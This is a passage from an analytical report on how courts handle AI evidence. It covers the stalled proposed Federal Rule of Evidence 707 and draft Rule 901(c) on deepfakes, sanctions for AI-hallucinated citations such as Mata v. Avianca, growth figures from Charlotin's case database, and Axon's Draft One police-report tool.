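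Nobody had sent a comment by early November 2025, but 59 had arrived by the deadline of February 16, 2026, and more than 70 by May, according to the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Of the 59, only 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The split is a poor guide to opinion among lawyers generally, since people with a complaint are more likely to write, but it did not show strong support for the rule.

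The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association supported the rule and told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The lack of a rule does the most harm in those cases, because a defendant who can't afford an expert has little chance of exposing a flaw in the software. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and so should meet the same standard, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

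LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed Rule 707 as redundant with existing rules. The Justice Department believed the problem had not yet appeared in court, and argued that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. It told the committee that it would prefer to have no Rule 707 at all. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also objected. Many people on both sides found the term "machine-generated" far too broad because it might include emails and faxes.

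The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supports the aim of the rule, but its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) predicts that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Lawyers might read a rule for AI evidence "without an expert" as encouragement to offer such evidence without one. Roth replied in her comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." She is right that judges can already admit such evidence, as the phone example shows. But the foundation worries that more lawyers would try to offer it once a rule described how, and nobody has evidence on that. Drafters can address this worry by making the expert compulsory or nearly so.

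### The redraft of May 2026

The committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. Another also required the expert at trial, which would have made Rule 707 almost a copy of Rule 702. Members preferred a version between the current position and a strict requirement. It normally requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

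| | Published text, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated" evidence equivalent to expert testimony | Products of "artificial intelligence" equivalent to expert testimony |
| Reliability standard | A cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | No requirement | Ordinarily necessary to get the evidence admitted |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | A condition of admission |
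| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Definition of AI | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute |

The change of coverage relies on a definition of AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." This excludes fax machines, but it is much less clear whether it excludes the many forensic tools that mix AI with conventional software. The Justice Department also pointed out that its own definition is different. Rule 707 applies a reliability test, but a judge would first have to apply an origin test to decide whether the rule covers the evidence. Roth's suggested wording, "computer-generated conclusions," would avoid most of this difficulty because it depends on what the output does.

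The committee also drafted a long note on how judges should apply the rule. A judge would consider whether the training data represented the population in the case and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge would also consider the records the system keeps, whether others could reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and how much the opposing party had learned about how it works.

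The hardest case in the note is a system whose reasoning nobody can explain. A judge should usually exclude its output, but the party offering it could still succeed by calling an expert to describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. This seems sensible to me, since plenty of sound forensic methods worked before anyone fully understood them. But it relies heavily on the validation studies, and a low error rate on a vendor's test data may mean little for a blurry image from a car park.

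### Why Rule 707 has not advanced

The redraft differed so much from the published text that the judiciary would have had to publish it again, and on May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to do that yet. At the suggestion of Judge James Dever, who chairs its parent body, the Standing Committee, it put both AI rules on the agenda for an autumn symposium with technologists and trial lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule was now more than three years from taking effect.

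The symposium was scheduled for the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks mainly for corporate defendants, had sent the committee its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* beforehand. The document starts with whether either rule is necessary, then turns to their wording. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause the courts difficulties, and OpenAI added that judges may have no reliable way to spot them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

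By November officials were close to shelving the project. Besides the dispute over how to define AI, Law360 reported worries about the burden on litigators and about using a slow rulemaking process for a technology that changes quickly. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, has proposed another approach, based on the law of hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mostly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make such a statement, so a list of a suspect's associates is hearsay if it comes from an absent detective's letter but not if it comes from an AI tool.

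Extending hearsay law to machines would reverse the default, excluding AI output unless its proponent found a recognised reason to admit it. The weakness of this approach is that the hearsay exceptions rest on human reasons for trust, such as a business's routine reliance on its own records, and few of them suit a language model. A new exception for well-tested software would need some measure of "well-tested", which brings back the questions in Rule 707. The committee's simpler reason for setting hearsay aside was that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

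### Rule 901 and the two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Authenticity has a much lower threshold than reliability. Under Rule 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a recording is genuine should still admit it if a credible witness recognises the voice, and let the jury decide.

That arrangement worked tolerably when convincing fakes were expensive. A voice clone will sound right to the victim's own friends, however, so a friend's honest recognition proves much less than it used to. Draft Rule 901(c) would deal with this in two steps:

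1. The party challenging the item must produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI.
2. If the challenger manages that, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

A prosecutor might offer a voicemail in which the defendant seems to threaten a witness. If the defendant merely calls it a deepfake, a friend's recognition of the voice is still enough. If the defendant produces phone records showing no call at that time, the prosecution needs stronger evidence, perhaps the original file and the carrier's data. A judge who thought the recording only 30% likely to be genuine would now exclude it. A challenger would also normally have to give notice before trial.

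The draft drew two opposite objections at the May meeting. Elizabeth Shapiro, for the Justice Department, wondered how anyone could make the first showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, answered that circumstances can reveal a fake, such as the device it came from or the files stored around it. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, was concerned that a defendant might make that showing with only a sworn statement denying being the person in the video.

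Both concerns are fair. An honest victim of a well-made fake may have no evidence except a denial, and a guilty defendant can swear to the same denial. The draft lets each judge decide how much weight to give an affidavit with no supporting evidence, and the rule's effect depends largely on that decision.

Other members doubted that AI fakes need their own rule, because courts have dealt with forgeries for centuries and knowingly offering a fake is already a crime. Furman thought deepfakes differ from older forgeries in how easy they are to make, how hard they are to detect and how strongly a video affects a jury. He also raised the idea of a rule covering all fakes, so that the committee would not have to define generative AI. Capra resisted because a general rule would unsettle the law courts have already developed for evidence such as social media posts.

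Genuine evidence may also lose its force. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes defence lawyers who have begun to use a "deepfake defense", casting doubt on authentic recordings because fakes are now so easy to make. Judges can already limit this tactic to some extent. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the defendant's case.

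For now, the committee does not think an amendment is warranted. It intends to polish the wording of Rule 901(c) and keep the draft in reserve so that it can move quickly if deepfakes become common. Having a draft ready would save little time, however. Furman told members that even if they published the rule in the summer of 2026, it could not take effect before December 2028. Most of that time goes to public comment and approval by higher bodies, which even a finished draft must go through.

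### What a survey of 931 judges can show

The committee's main evidence for waiting is a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The center wrote to every federal trial judge, including magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and 931 of them, about 45%, replied. Fifteen had handled a deepfake challenge. Of the rest, 82% said they would want some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication, much like the first step of Rule 901(c), and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

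Fifteen out of 931 is 1.6%, which suggests only that open disputes about deepfakes were rare in federal courts up to the spring of 2026. Even that is somewhat uncertain, because more than half of the judges did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Furman expected the problem to appear sooner in state courts, for example in family cases, so federal courts may also be the wrong place to look for it.

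The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that fooled everyone, and its total is a poor guide to the number of fakes. Fifteen challenges could mean 150 fakes if lawyers notice and challenge only one in ten, or none if all fifteen recordings were genuine and the challenges were tactical. The present rules may also hold down the number of challenges, because a lawyer gains little from a challenge if a single witness can defeat it.

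One reply to the survey described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audiovisual evidence that had led to another person's indictment. No judge ruled on whether the evidence was authentic, and the matter came up only at the fabricator's sentencing, so a strict count of courtroom challenges might not include the case.

Rule 901(c) would not necessarily have helped. Grand juries, which issue federal indictments, do not apply the rules of evidence except those on privilege. The rule also depends on an opponent who suspects a fake and can support the suspicion, so it would miss the same undetected fakes that the survey misses. The case for the rule rests on disputes where a party has real grounds to doubt a recording but the judge currently has to send it to the jury anyway.

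A few such disputes have reached the courts. Capra told the committee about a New York appeal in which the majority excluded a video as a possible deepfake, while a dissenting judge complained that the majority had shifted the burden of proof. In a federal case in Virginia, the judge admitted a video based on a witness's testimony despite a credible challenge. Capra thought Rule 901(c) would have changed both results. The two courts faced similar doubts and reached opposite results, which supports a common rule more strongly than the survey counts against one.

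### State v. Horcasitas

The best-known AI exhibit in an American court was a video that, unlike the usual deepfake, nobody tried to pass off as real. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (Delfino, 2025) recounts that Pelkey's family played the video, which lasted nearly four minutes, at the sentencing hearing in May 2025.

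The video showed an AI likeness of Pelkey that spoke in a copy of his voice and began by identifying itself as an AI recreation. It then addressed Horcasitas, suggested that in another life the two might have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words based on what she believed her brother would have said. The judge, Todd Lang, praised the video from the bench and said he had heard the forgiveness in it. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecution had requested.

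On September 30, 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence because of the video.

Neither of the committee's drafts would have prevented this. The video was authentic under Rule 901 because it was what the family said it was. A validation study could not have supported it as expert opinion, since no test could establish what a dead man would have said to his killer. The rules of evidence also mostly do not apply at sentencing, where judges may hear a wide range of material and Arizona gives victims' families a broad right to speak.

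That right makes the case hard. Wales could have told the judge, in her own name, that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas. The content would have been the same, but the judge would have heard a grieving sister's opinion. The AI video made her opinion look like a statement by the victim, in his own face and voice, and a warning at the start does not necessarily cancel that effect. A disclosure rule relies on people to discount material correctly once they know where it came from. Here an experienced judge knew the video was AI-generated and still responded as if he had heard from Pelkey.

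### Canadian rules

Ontario has gone further than the US federal courts in turning the two questions into rules for civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee consulted the legal profession in 2025. A Toronto lawyers' organisation questioned whether any change was needed, and the committee then substantially rewrote the draft. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, told Wilbur that the aim was to give judges control over AI evidence, not to prohibit it.

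When a party acknowledges that its evidence is AI output, a judge could require the party to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to provide evidence that the result is valid and reliable. The drafters were particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and the kinds of bias that Ontario's human rights law forbids.

Prompts caused the most difficulty. Lauwers gave the example of an employer who asks an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues. If the employer asks about the worker's *lack* of productivity instead, the answer will be different. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and professional privilege may protect them. The draft therefore does not force a party to disclose them, but a party that withholds them risks the judge refusing the evidence.

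Under Ontario's draft, once a judge finds that evidence is undisclosed AI-generated content, it is presumed inadmissible unless the party offering it can justify it. This is harsher than the American draft, Rule 901(c), but applies later. Rule 901(c) shifts the burden when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, whereas Ontario's presumption seems to need an actual finding, which is hard to get if the fake is good. Ontario's approach might do more to encourage honesty about ordinary uses of AI, such as enhancing a photograph. A party only has to show that the enhancement is reliable if it declares it, but probably loses the exhibit if it hides the enhancement and gets caught.

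The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued guidelines in 2024 on the courts' own use of AI. Under the guidelines, judges should not delegate decisions to AI and should insist on tools whose output they can explain. The guidelines do not set conditions for evidence. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that Canadian litigators expect both more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

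### Whether the existing rules already do the work

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts have the tools they need to handle deepfakes, and she repeated the argument in a talk that Starling Lab (2026) summarised. Judges have kept out dubious AI evidence without any new rule.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County, the defence offered a bystander's phone video that a technician had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it under the *Frye* test because the software had added detail that the phone never recorded and forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his damages calculation and could not remember what he had typed. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on several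 court computers and got slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it.

In both decisions, a witness came to court to defend the AI's output, a situation Rule 702 and *Frye* already cover. The decisions are often cited as proof that the old rules are enough, but they offer little guidance when the output is presented by an officer who simply ran the tool. In that situation, the federal rules allow a judge to demand proof of reliability but do not clearly require it. A careful judge with a well-prepared defence lawyer will probably reach the right result anyway. Rule 707 would matter most in front of a less careful judge, or for a defendant whose lawyer did not know to object.

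The existing rules are less adequate on authenticity. A judge can require some grounds before hearing a deepfake claim, as most of the surveyed judges would, but cannot adopt the higher standard of proof in the second step of proposed Rule 901(c), because Rule 901 sets a lower one. Whether this justifies an amendment now depends on how many disputed recordings would meet the lower standard but not the higher one, which cannot be determined from the available evidence. Courts could help by logging every authenticity dispute and its outcome, which would require no amendment.

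### Whether court rules reach the makers of the tools

Courts, like other gatekeepers, can pressure developers only through their customers. That pressure could be strong for vendors of forensic software, because police departments buy facial-recognition and phone-analysis tools partly to obtain convictions, and a tool whose results judges refuse to admit is worth much less to them. Under the committee's draft note, a judge would ask whether outside researchers could get access to the system, for instance through research licences, and whether anyone could audit its records. A vendor that refused such licences would make its customers' evidence easier to exclude. Ontario's power to ask about training data would work the same way. If a developer kept that information secret, a party could lose its evidence because of the developer's decision.

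The makers of general chatbots have much less reason to care, because courtroom evidence is a tiny part of what people use ChatGPT or Copilot for. The ruling in *Weber* is unlikely to have noticeably reduced Microsoft's sales.

These rules put even less pressure on companies whose tools can produce deepfakes. A person who fabricates a voicemail wants it to pass as genuine, and will not switch generators because a court excluded the last recording. Rule 901(c) might have more effect on the market for cameras that sign their files. If the party offering a recording more often had to prove that it was authentic, police departments and insurers would have a reason to pay for these cameras, which would make the provenance records described earlier more valuable. Under the current threshold, one witness who recognises a face can authenticate a recording at no cost.

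## Court sanctions for AI-written filings

A legal brief is argument, not evidence, so the rules on expert testimony and authenticity do not apply to it. Courts control briefs through the people who sign them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court in a civil case certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The rule also applies to people without lawyers.

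Rule 11 is a reliability test that long predates chatbots. King County prosecutors refuse a report when it is submitted, whereas a court accepts the brief and deals with defects after an opponent or a judge notices them. The judge can then strike the paper, reprimand the signer, impose a penalty, make the signer pay the other side's costs, or refer a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities.

Signers who withdraw or correct a filing early often avoid sanctions. If the other side asks for sanctions, the signer has 21 days to do so. If the judge raises the matter, the federal appeals court that covers New York allows sanctions only for bad faith, which means more than carelessness.

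### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". He told it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT invented.

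Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked it for style but read none of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Judge Kevin Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming that he was going on vacation.

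On April 25 the lawyers filed excerpts of the invented opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different Varghese who had missed a flight. Schwartz had searched for the full opinion without finding it, and he knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. The lawyers did not admit what had happened until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

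In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and had misled him. He wrote that the record would look quite different if, in March or April, they had admitted what they had done. He imposed one $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

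Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, loaded its text anyway, including links to other fake cases, and removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Credit for owning up

Later judges have also based the penalty on what the lawyer did after someone spotted the problem. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, collects several examples. A Colorado lawyer who found his own error before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit made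 a similar remark when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline penalty, while candour, delay and blame-shifting often decide how far the actual penalty departs from it.

The outcome also depends on the judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to be careful. Judge Hamilton dissented, finding "an astonishing number" of bad citations and calling for sanctions like those the court had recently imposed on others.

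When courts are lenient with lawyers who admit their errors, false cases come out of the record quickly, which is what a court most needs. This leniency does less to make lawyers check before filing, because a careless lawyer who plans to apologise can expect a light penalty.

### Counting the cases

Nearly every figure on the subject comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin started in spring 2025. It covers decisions from many countries that discuss a party's use of AI in more than a passing way. The court must have found or implied that the party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation isn't normally enough. Charlotin does include some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning. The database excludes fake citations unrelated to AI and AI-assisted filings that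 caused no trouble.

The database held 116 cases on May 25, 2025, when Willison (2025) linked to it in the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*. The December figure below comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the October figure from Vaquill AI, and the latest from Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The rate is the increase in cases divided by the number of days. From December to May, for example, the database gained 765 cases in 152 days, or about five a day.

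| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

These rates measure how fast one researcher's list grew, not how often people file fake citations. One distortion is that some older decisions are added late. By late November 2026, Charlotin had logged 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. So about 250 of the cases added since then were decisions from 2025 or before, though some of those date from the last two weeks of December.

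Detection has also improved. In the past year judges have begun to scold lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations, and in at least two cases they refused to award fees or relief for that reason, the ABA Journal reports. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin is searching harder, but not to the idea that judges and opponents are looking harder, since a fake that nobody noticed in 2023 left no decision to find.

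AI use among lawyers has also grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, students who work at law firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings without errors, so there is no error rate. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) described the 719 cases then on the list as a tiny share of American litigation. Charlotin also told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

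Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as late cases are added. Another 59 cases, or 16% more, would bring the third quarter level with the second quarter's current total, though the second will presumably gain a few too. The fourth quarter has had the least time for additions. A real fall looks likely, but its size won't be clear until well into 2027.

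### Who gets caught

Most people caught in the United States have no lawyer. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) read the orders in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and looked up each lawyer's firm. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible for the filing in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

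The figures cannot show that small firms are more careless, because American legal practice consists largely of small firms and nobody knows what share of all briefs they file. Their circumstances do make errors more likely, since a solo lawyer has no colleague to check a draft and may lack a full research subscription, as Schwartz did. A better subscription wouldn't eliminate errors. Commercial legal research tools with AI hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a preregistered evaluation that *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites.

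Fines are less common than the publicity suggests. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The largest sum, about $110,000 in an Oregon case, included the other side's legal fees. A large firm can easily absorb $3,000. A suspension is much worse for a solo lawyer than for a partner in a large firm, because a solo lawyer has no colleagues to keep serving the clients.

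People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, and judges hesitate to fine them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving AI mistakes in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a big fine. The greater risk for them is losing the case. In 2023 a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint over fabricated citations and awarded costs against them. Losing a case can hurt far more than a fine, but it is a poor deterrent because many of these people will be in court only once and don't read the legal press.

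The earlier deterrence inequality also assumes that people know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. A bigger fine won't deter someone who believes ChatGPT can't make up cases, although news of the fine might correct that belief.

### Standing orders and their alternatives

Some judges decided that Rule 11 was not enough and issued widely differing *standing orders*, which apply to every case before that judge or court. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. Judge Sharon Coleman in Chicago prohibits using AI to "draft memoranda". Magistrate Judge Phillip Caraballo in Pennsylvania requires the parties to certify that they "checked the accuracy" of anything AI generated, including every citation, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog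 (2026).

Other judges think these orders do little good. In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, explains why she published guidance instead. She argues that knowing a lawyer used AI does not tell her whether the brief is accurate, and that a certificate may create false confidence. Lawyers and litigants also have to keep track of every judge's version, which is hardest for small firms and people without lawyers. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* adds that some orders are so broad that they cover AI tools with no tendency to hallucinate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, while the federal judges of western North Carolina adopted one, as Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial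 Intelligence* reports.

The Eastern District of Virginia has no AI-specific orders. In a June 2026 speech, Judge Leonie Brinkema confirmed that its Alexandria division does not plan any, but said that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions (Baker Botts, *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, 2026). In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court added a general requirement to the state's court rules that filers verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed a similar rule, and the State Bar of California wants to add verification to lawyers' duty of candour.

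Florida's rule seems better designed than an order to disclose AI use, because a quick search exposes a false citation but not a hidden use of AI. The rule adds little to the duty Rule 11 already imposes in federal courts, except that signers have to think specifically about their citations when they file.

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these orders reduces errors. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) says that disclosure requirements are not working and cites more than 1,500 American cases in three years, but that total combines courts with and without orders. A useful test would compare similar courts before and after one of them adopted an order, checking a random sample of briefs from each. Counting sanctions alone would mislead, since a judge who issues an AI order probably also looks harder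 for fake citations.

The UK has had fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 by late October, including suspected ones. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed in an interim report that expert witnesses should have to declare AI use, but that lawyers who take professional responsibility for a document should not. Judges have also asked for experts to declare it. The distinction makes sense because anyone can look up the authorities in a brief, while a court relies on an expert's judgment and needs to know whether it is the expert's own.

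### When the expert's citations are false

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state's attorney general defended it with declarations from two professors. One of them, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, had used GPT-4o to help write his declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He normally checks references with software when he writes academic papers, but had not done so here.

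In the District of Minnesota's January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock was qualified and that his mistake was innocent. She still excluded his declaration, because he had made it under penalty of perjury and the false sources had destroyed his credibility with her. She also refused to consider a corrected version, but she did not exclude the other professor's declaration.

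Provinzino was stricter with Hancock than many judges are with lawyers who confess promptly. A lawyer's credibility matters less to the result than a witness's, because the judge can read the cited law directly. Provinzino suggested that Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output, which would create a private disclosure rule between lawyer and witness.

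Because the hearing was at an early stage, Provinzino did not apply the full test for expert evidence. A federal court in Washington state later applied it and excluded an expert's report under Rule 702 because invented citations made the opinions inherently unreliable, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The lawyer had helped prepare the report with two AI tools that she said she did not understand. Neither court needed the draft Rule 707, because a human expert was offering the opinion and existing law already applied.

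### Whether sanctions have failed

By Vaquill AI's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 12, 2026. Many people had expected the embarrassment of *Mata* to teach the profession a lesson, and Willison hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one whom judges called out in four cases within 30 days. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) calls sanctions reactive and unevenly applied, and quotes an Indiana judge who raised the penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

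On a more favourable reading, the courts have been catching errors that were bound to occur when lawyers took up a new tool. If the pace of the first nine months or so held, 2026 would end with about 460 American lawyer cases, a little over twice the 2025 total. If lawyers filed more than about 2.2 times as many AI-assisted briefs in 2026 as in 2025, the share of those briefs with a caught error fell. Nobody has counted these briefs, and surveys of how many lawyers use AI can't supply the number, because one lawyer may use it for a single brief and another for fifty.

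A falling share would not prove that sanctions worked, either, since the tools changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with GPT-3.5, 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o from 2024, and 6.6% with GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The documents averaged about 11 citations each, so if errors were independent, about 13% of documents would contain at least one false citation at the 1.2% rate, and about 53% would at the 6.6% rate. Errors probably cluster, so the real shares would be lower. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so this experiment cannot confirm or refute Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent decline.

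The evidence that sanctions fail to deter is strongest for people without lawyers, who rarely hear of them, and inconclusive for lawyers. There is much better evidence that courts can catch fake cases when someone checks, and the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers free tools for this. But some of the checking falls to the courts. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, complained that her court, one of the busiest in the country, has "scant resources to spare" for hunting down AI citations (Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

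Errors may also be shifting to kinds that are harder to check. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs and had AI systems search for them. The best system reliably caught cases that do not exist but only 53% of wrong page references. Overall it found 84% of the errors, but its accuracy score implies that about six in ten of its flags were mistaken. Some of those flags may have been right, since the system also found real mistakes in briefs written before chatbots. Even so, a court that relied on it would spend much of its time checking false alarms.

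The National Law Review article proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's filing system can reject a citation with no matching text. This works only if nobody can produce a copy of an invented case, but Schwartz and LoDuca did so in April 2023, when ChatGPT supplied the opinions as well as the citations. A safer approach would be for the filing system to look up each citation in the courts' own records. That would stop most invented cases before a judge or an opponent spent time on them, though people would still have to check whether the real cases support the argument.

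## Prosecutors and AI-written police reports

Prosecutors have no database to check a police report against, as courts do for citations, because the report is often the only official account of what happened. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) lists the decisions that rely on these reports, including probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy.

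Prosecutors have leverage because police depend on them to pursue cases. Police write reports for other purposes too, such as insurance claims and crime statistics, but if a prosecutor refuses an arrest report, an officer who saved twenty minutes by using AI has to rewrite it or the case will collapse.

### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Axon's Draft One writes draft police reports from body-camera audio. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of up to about 800 words. The officer can also type or dictate extra details. A variant of ChatGPT turns this material into a first-person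 narrative. It does not process the video, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the technology.

If the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft contains a bracketed placeholder, and the officer cannot submit the report without removing it. The draft also omits anything the officer saw or smelled but never mentioned, so Axon advises officers to say aloud what they observe during the call. After editing, the officer types their name under a statement that by default ends, "If needed, I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report."

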